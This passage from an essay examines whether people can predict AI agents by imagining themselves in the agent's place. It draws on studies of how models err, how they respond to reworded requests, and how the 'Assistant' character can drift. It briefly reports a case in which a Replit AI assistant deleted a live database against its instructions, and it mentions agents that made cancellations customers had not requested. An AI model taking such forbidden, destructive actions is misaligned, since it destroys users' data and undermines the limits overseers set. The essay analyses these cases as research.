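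People got 90% of the test right when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, and 86% when it put Presley higher. Three openly available models, which learned the statements through fine-tuning (further training on new material), got 79% and 73%. The models had learned the original statements perfectly but did no better than chance when the names were reversed. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because Han and McClelland left out 18 of the 72 people for not learning the original statements well enough.

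The models did better when the statements were in the prompt, though still not as well as people. A speaker's request is also in the prompt, so the poor results after fine-tuning matter less for requests than for what a firm trains into its agent. If a firm fine-tuned an agent on sentences such as "Drafts marked 'B' are live", the agent might not be able to answer the question "How do we mark live drafts?"

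People and models also generalise differently from examples in a prompt. Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared them on a game in which players infer a concept from sample numbers. Someone who sees 16 might infer a rule, such as powers of two, or go by similarity and think of numbers near 16. People switched between the two and could generalise from a single example, while models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. A speaker who shows the agent one file to keep may therefore be wrong to expect it to infer what sort of file they mean.

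*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) gives the clearest example of an inhuman mistake. It tested people and models on words such as "this" and "that" in several languages. Only about 0.5% of people chose answers that combined incompatible readings, such as "all of the above". Models often chose that option, apparently because it is a good strategy in other multiple-choice puzzles.

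Models share some quite specific human errors, but they also make errors that hardly any person makes. The evidence therefore doesn't support assuming that they are generally like us or generally unlike us. A speaker who knows only that a model learned from human writing can't predict which kind of error to expect from a particular request.

### Denying an understanding that is there

Hans's investigators also underestimated him. Stumpf admitted he hadn't expected to find visible signals, because he couldn't believe a horse would see movements a sharp-eyed circus manager had missed. He assumed Hans could see no more than a person could, so he overlooked the horse's real skill, which was noticing such movements.

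The primatologist Frans de Waal used "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see human-like capacities in animals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to people who dismiss a model's capacity because the model doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish this mistake from overlooking the possibility that a model failed for reasons unrelated to the capacity.

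Queloz and Beckmann describe research on how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes eight months after June. The model turns June into 6, adds 8 with the same internal mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 back into February. Few people would do it that way, but the method is sound, and the model also uses it for weekdays and hours. This gives us reason to expect correct answers to new questions of the same kind.

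They also describe a model that failed even though it had the knowledge it needed. Vafa and other colleagues trained a small model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, but some of its routes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when forced to make detours. The researchers concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in the model's internal activity. On unfamiliar kinds of route, the model kept track of its position too weakly and sometimes moved as if it were at a different junction.

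Queloz and Beckmann therefore object to the comparison with Potemkin's villages, which were only fronts, because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognize that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. In people, the abilities to explain a task, do it and spot mistakes in it usually go together. In a language model they may depend on separate mechanisms, so success or failure at one is weak evidence about the others.

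Suppose the agent deletes the contract but, when asked, correctly says that the contract was in force and that the speaker would have wanted to keep it. By the definition used here, the agent may well have understood that part of the request, since it could tell what would satisfy the speaker. Making the agent say whether the speaker would want to keep each file before deleting it might prevent such mistakes, but it wouldn't help with an agent that couldn't tell.

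Observers can also set the standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of people expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring their own slips. Similarly, a speaker who stops using an agent after it loses one file should consider how many files a human colleague would have lost in the same number of folders.

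Still, people have some reason to react more strongly to mistakes a person wouldn't make, as the parents did when a chatbot confused car seats with baby food. An odd mistake is evidence that the system can misread requests in ways the speaker's checks weren't designed to catch. The speaker should trust it less with new kinds of request, but needn't conclude that it misunderstood all the requests it handled correctly.

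### Finding out how far the assumption extends

To justify treating an agent like a person, researchers would have to compare the mistakes that agents and people make after passing the same checks. They could collect a large, varied set of folders, including unusual ones, and decide beforehand which files a listener should keep. They could then give the folders to agents and office workers, with the same instructions and chance to practise. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that people often get practice trials in such comparisons while models get none.

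A study should mainly measure how often a listener that has passed the checks then makes a mistake that people hardly ever make. If agents make such mistakes about as rarely as office workers, a speaker can use the same checks for both, at least for requests of this kind. If agents make them more often, the speaker needs checks based on the mistakes agents make. The study would also replace the earlier guess of 0.2 for the probability that an agent reads requests as people do.

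The study would have to be large. If an agent makes no odd mistakes in *n* independent folders, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of odd mistakes is below roughly 3/*n*. Researchers would need 300 folders without an odd mistake to bring this limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. The result would apply only to folders like those in the study, and researchers would need to repeat at least part of the study when developers changed the model.

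Evidence from inside the model could help with folders unlike any in the study. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands something if it has sound internal mechanisms for it, uses them reliably and correctly, and its behavior is controlled by them. The models in the research on implausible arguments met only part of this standard. They had a mechanism that correctly distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones, but other mechanisms often outweighed it.

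## Where simulation fails for listeners unlike us

A speaker who doubts that an agent responds as people do can still try to simulate it by pretending to have its information and aims and then working out what to do. But the speaker may imagine the wrong information or aims, process them differently from the agent, or draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

### Pretending to receive what the listener receives

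When people simulate each other, much of the pretending consists of imagining that they have changed places. Gordon gives the example of a bear that approaches one person while a stranger watches from a distance. The stranger isn't frightened but would be if the two swapped places, so an observer can predict either person's reaction by imagining being where that person is. Gordon thinks social roles, such as waiter and diner, work in much the same way. The speaker can likewise imagine sitting at the new colleague's desk.

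A language model receives text, and sometimes images, but not the scene around the speaker. Suppose the speaker asks for someone to clear out the old files just after a meeting about an office move, with boxes in the corridor and someone complaining that the shared drive is full. The colleague notices all this and can tell what the clear-out is for, but the agent can't unless someone types in these details. To simulate the agent, the speaker has to set aside the whole scene, which is probably harder than setting aside one fact about drafts marked "B".

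The agent also receives text that the speaker doesn't see. Developers often put standing instructions before the speaker's request and hide them from the speaker. These may tell the agent to save storage or avoid asking questions. By the time the agent reaches the contract, it may also be working from the contents of forty other files. Speakers who imagine reading only their one-sentence request are therefore imagining the wrong input. If the developer makes the full text available, the speaker can at least read it all and simulate from that.

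Nobody can simulate what a dog smells. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the general point in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find their way by the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms and catching insects by mouth, but Nagel argued that this shows only what it would be like for that person to behave as a bat does.

Nagel was writing about experience. An owner can judge whether a dog will fetch the right glove without knowing what smelling is like for the dog, but needs to know which gloves the dog can tell apart. If two gloves look identical but one smells of a stranger, the owner's simulation doesn't distinguish them. The owner can account for the difference only by drawing on general knowledge about dogs.

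### Running the request through a human mind

Even with the right inputs, the speaker can run them only through a human mind. Simulating a listener means reusing the same type of mechanism the listener uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism as a physical structure, such as part of the brain. On a strict reading, nobody can simulate a language model, even if they can predict it well.

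However, the entry separates mechanisms from processes and identifies a process by what it computes and how. Working out the grammar of a sentence, for example, is a process that a brain and a computer can both carry out. Under a looser definition of simulation, a person could therefore simulate a model whenever the two process a request in the same way. Researchers can check whether they do by rewording requests.

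A speaker might say "Clear the old files out of this folder" or "Please go through this folder and remove the old files." Both requests mean the same thing to the speaker, who will predict the same response to each. If an agent keeps a contract in the folder after one request but deletes it after the other, the speaker's prediction must be wrong for one of them.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a blog post of at least 400 words. A language model wrote three rewordings of each request, and an automated check filtered out faulty ones. GPT-5 met the requirements for 95.9% of requests in their original wording and for 90.4% in all four wordings. For the much older GPT-3.5, the figures were 61.6% and 48.4%. When GPT-5 succeeded with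 the original wording, it failed at least one rewording about one time in 17. GPT-3.5 did so about one time in five.

This needn't lead to many wrong predictions. If GPT-5 fails one of the four wordings in each of those cases, these failures make a speaker who always predicts success wrong about only 1.4% of the wordings (5.5% divided by four). Dong and colleagues also report an 18.3% drop for GPT-5, but that figure includes versions with an extra instruction or a changed requirement, which a speaker wouldn't hear as the same request. Their program checked requirements such as length and format, but not whether the blog post gave good advice.

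Rewording can matter more when a model carries out a task in several steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general questions that often required searching the web or reading files. Each task had five rewordings, and the researchers divided the success rate on these by the success rate on the originals.

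Most of the leading models did only slightly worse on the reworded airline tasks, but several did markedly worse on the reworded general questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few actions to choose from, so it often still picks the right one after a slight misreading. An agent searching the web may take a different path and build on its mistake. Clearing a folder of mixed documents seems closer to the general questions. Some rewordings contained typos and abbreviations such as "pls", so spelling may account for part of the drop, though few human colleagues would have trouble with such an abbreviation.

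Rabanser and colleagues also gave agents each task five times in the same words. Agents that succeeded at a task in some runs often failed in others, so some of the apparent effect of rewording may be variation that would have occurred with the same wording. This variation is also a problem for simulation, because a speaker who imagines doing the job usually arrives at one decision, whereas the agent may keep the contract in four runs and delete it in the fifth.

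In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 76.3% to 73.7%. But a model could get different questions right and keep almost the same average, so the average can hide a change in how it handles the one request a speaker cares about.

It also matters whether people hear the wordings as equivalent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that evaluate other systems' answers. Three people compared each pair of wordings and, on average, rated them 76 out of 100 for asking for the same evaluation. The models' verdicts still agreed poorly across wordings. Because people didn't rate the wordings as fully equivalent, the models may partly have been responding to differences that people also noticed.

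Neither Dong et al. nor Rabanser et al. measured how people respond to the same rewordings. People are sensitive to wording too, and find an operation more attractive when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A speaker who shares that reaction will reproduce it when simulating the listener. A listener's sensitivity to wording therefore makes simulation fail only when the speaker isn't sensitive in the same way.

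### Are newer models steadier?

Newer models are generally more consistent, though how much more depends on the task. Dong and colleagues found that later models usually did better across different versions of a request, and that letting a model reason longer before answering usually helped. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest improvements in the latest models they tested.

Two other studies found that rewording had little effect. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same moral verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten scenarios. This is a rough test because it used only ten scenarios and two possible verdicts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared original and reworded versions of 262 decision problems on four models and found no statistically reliable change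 in how often the models made the choice under study. Its researchers warn that other kinds of rewording might still have an effect.

The evidence from open-ended requests is less reassuring. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine something alien and scored how far their answers departed from familiar forms. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each model gave only ten answers per wording, so chance explains part of the spread. A conventional answer might also have met the request just as well as a strange one. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, says that leading models still often respond differently to equivalent prompts, but the research it cites on how large the differences can be dates from 2024.

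A speaker can thus be fairly confident that rewording won't affect whether a current model writes 400 words when asked, but has less reason to be confident about which of a hundred doubtful files it will keep.

### From the prediction to the listener

The speaker attributes the result of the simulation to the listener. For example, the speaker imagines understanding the request and keeping the contract, so they expect the agent to keep it too, and it does. But the agent may have tried to delete the file and failed because it was read-only. A correct prediction is weaker evidence of understanding when the same behaviour was likely without it.

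Say the speaker thinks there is an even chance that the agent understands the request, and that otherwise it deletes one file in five at random. An agent deleting at random would keep the contract 80% of the time. Seeing the contract survive therefore raises the probability of understanding only from 50% to about 56%, assuming that an agent that understood would certainly keep it:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

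If the agent also deletes an outdated price list, which it would do 20% of the time if it were deleting at random, the probability rises to about 86%. The speaker may have found both outcomes equally easy to predict, but the deletion is much better evidence.

People can also wrongly conclude that a listener who oversteps a limit didn't understand it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions forbade this. Someone who imagines receiving such an instruction will usually imagine obeying it, so the deletion looks like proof that the assistant hadn't understood.

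But the person imagining this has assumed obedience as well as understanding. The assistant may have made the deletion because it failed to see that the ban covered what it was doing. Or it may have been able to tell exactly what the ban covered, but made the deletion because something else, such as its training to finish tasks, had more influence on its behaviour.

To find out whether a system understood a ban, someone could repeat the ban in a test environment and ask whether particular actions would break it, such as emptying one table or restoring last week's backup over today's data. If the system sorts such cases correctly, it understands the ban and probably broke it for another reason. Rabanser and colleagues suggest rewording the ban and testing whether the system still obeys it. A system that breaks the ban only in certain wordings may be misreading those. If it breaks the ban in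 every wording but can still say which actions are forbidden, it probably isn't misreading it. Clearer instructions might help with a misreading, but removing the system's permission to delete would prevent the loss in either case.

How often a model breaks rules also doesn't show how well it understands them. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check records of the airline tasks for violations, such as wrong refunds or cancellations the customer hadn't requested. The newest leading models committed far fewer violations than older ones. They may understand the rules better, or they may just be better at following rules that the older models also understood.

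### Thinking about the same subject

Heal's co-cognition suggests a reply to the objection that the speaker has only a human mind to run. By thinking about contracts, the speaker should be able to predict any listener that reasons correctly about them, whatever its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chess player who predicts an opponent's next move by imagining being in the opponent's place. This also works against a computer if only one move avoids checkmate, and the player doesn't have to know how the program searches for moves. But when a dozen moves are reasonable, the player can't predict which one the computer will choose just by knowing which moves are reasonable.

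The same is true of the folder. If a contract is in force and the firm may need it, that is a decisive reason to keep it, and any listener that reasons well about the job should find that reason. Rewording the request doesn't change the reason, so Heal would expect a listener that reasons well to succeed with all four wordings, as GPT-5 did for most requests. But the reasons may not settle whether to keep a blurred photograph, or whether to ask first. A dog can think about fewer of the subjects its owner thinks about. Both can keep track of where a ball has rolled, but the dog can't think about leases.

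Heal's reply also assumes much of what the speaker wanted to find out. If the speaker predicts that the agent will keep the contract because it reasons correctly about contracts, that prediction isn't evidence that the agent reasons correctly about them. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's answers about which of several agreements are still in force. Once the speaker has that evidence, they can use co-cognition to think through an unfamiliar lease and work out what the agent should conclude, without having seen the agent deal with a lease before.

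### When the correction does the work

Speakers can also correct their simulations when a prediction fails, as Gordon expects them to. If the agent throws away a scan it couldn't read, the speaker can imagine the next folder with a blank page in place of each scan. This is still simulation, because the speaker's own judgement produces the prediction.

For other corrections, the speaker has nothing to imagine. A log might show that the agent keeps 95% of current contracts in small folders but only 70% in folders of more than 200 files. The speaker would keep the contracts in both, so imagining the larger folder doesn't lead them to predict the lower rate. They have to get it from the log, and someone who had read the log without imagining the job would make the same prediction. Likewise, a speaker will imagine the same reaction to two requests that mean the same to them, so if they expect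 different responses, they are using knowledge of language models.

At that point the account has become theory-based, or relies on the agent's record. Simulation also saves the speaker less effort as there are more corrections to learn. It contributes less to the speaker's predictions, even though those predictions may be better than before.

### Simulating the character

For language models, a defender of simulation can say that the speaker should simulate the character the model is playing rather than the model itself. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They think this lets people use ordinary ideas such as belief and desire while remembering how unlike a human the system is. A reader can predict what a fictional detective will do without knowing how the novelist's brain works, and the speaker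 can similarly imagine what a careful, helpful office assistant would do with the folder. Since the model learned to produce such characters from human writing, a human mind should be a reasonable guide to them.

A model can't keep playing a character who sorts files correctly, across varied cases, without sorting them correctly, and that is what understanding the request requires. Some people will object that the character's understanding is only pretended, like the skill of an actor who plays a surgeon, but the actor can play that part without being able to operate.

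The more serious difficulty is that the character may change. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, and warn against picturing an actor who has studied one part in advance, because the model starts with a range of characters that fit the conversation and narrows it as the conversation continues. If so, the character is least settled at the first request, when the speaker knows least about the agent and has to rely most on imagination.

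Developers now train models to keep to a default character, often called the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this character to a direction in a model's internal activity and describes the model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Users can deliberately push the model away from the Assistant, and it can also drift away in some kinds of ordinary conversation. A speaker who doesn't notice the drift will keep expecting the model to respond like a careful assistant.

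Simulating the character can also fail even while the model is playing it, because the model can't do everything the character could. A careful office assistant could read the scan and would remember what the speaker said that morning, but the model may do neither. The model may also keep a contract when asked to "clear out" old files but delete it when asked to "remove" them, which a careful assistant wouldn't do. To anticipate such failures, the speaker needs to know about the model as well as the character.

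### An experiment to separate the replies

Researchers could test these replies by having people predict an agent's decisions before and after its character shifts. The agent would be a model whose internal activity they can measure, to check its position relative to the Assistant. Some conversations would leave the character in place and others would shift it. They would also confirm that the shifted model still answered questions about the documents correctly, since Heal's reply applies only to a listener that reasons well.

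Each folder would call for two kinds of decision. The documents would settle some, such as whether to keep a lease that is still in force. Others would depend on temperament, such as whether to ask before deleting an unlabelled photograph. Participants would read everything the agent had received, to prevent mistakes about the inputs, but would see no record of its earlier decisions. The replies then lead to different expectations about how accurate the participants will be:

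| Decision | Character | If correct reasoning makes simulation work | If the human-like character makes it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lease? | In place | Accurate | Accurate |
| Ask about the photograph? | In place | Less accurate | Accurate |
| Keep the lease? | Shifted | Accurate | Less accurate |
| Ask about the photograph? | Shifted | Less accurate | Less accurate |

To test how much corrections contribute, the researchers would give a log of the agent's past decisions to two more groups. One would predict the agent's decisions about the real files. The other would see only coded descriptions, such as "type 4 file, large folder", in both the log and the test, and so couldn't imagine doing the job. If both groups did equally well, and better than participants without the log, the corrections would explain the improvement. If the group with the real files did better, especially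 on kinds of file missing from the log, simulation would still be helping people predict the agent's decisions.

The agent should receive each request several times and in more than one wording. Participants would then predict how often it keeps each file, because there is no single decision to predict if it keeps the lease in three runs out of five.
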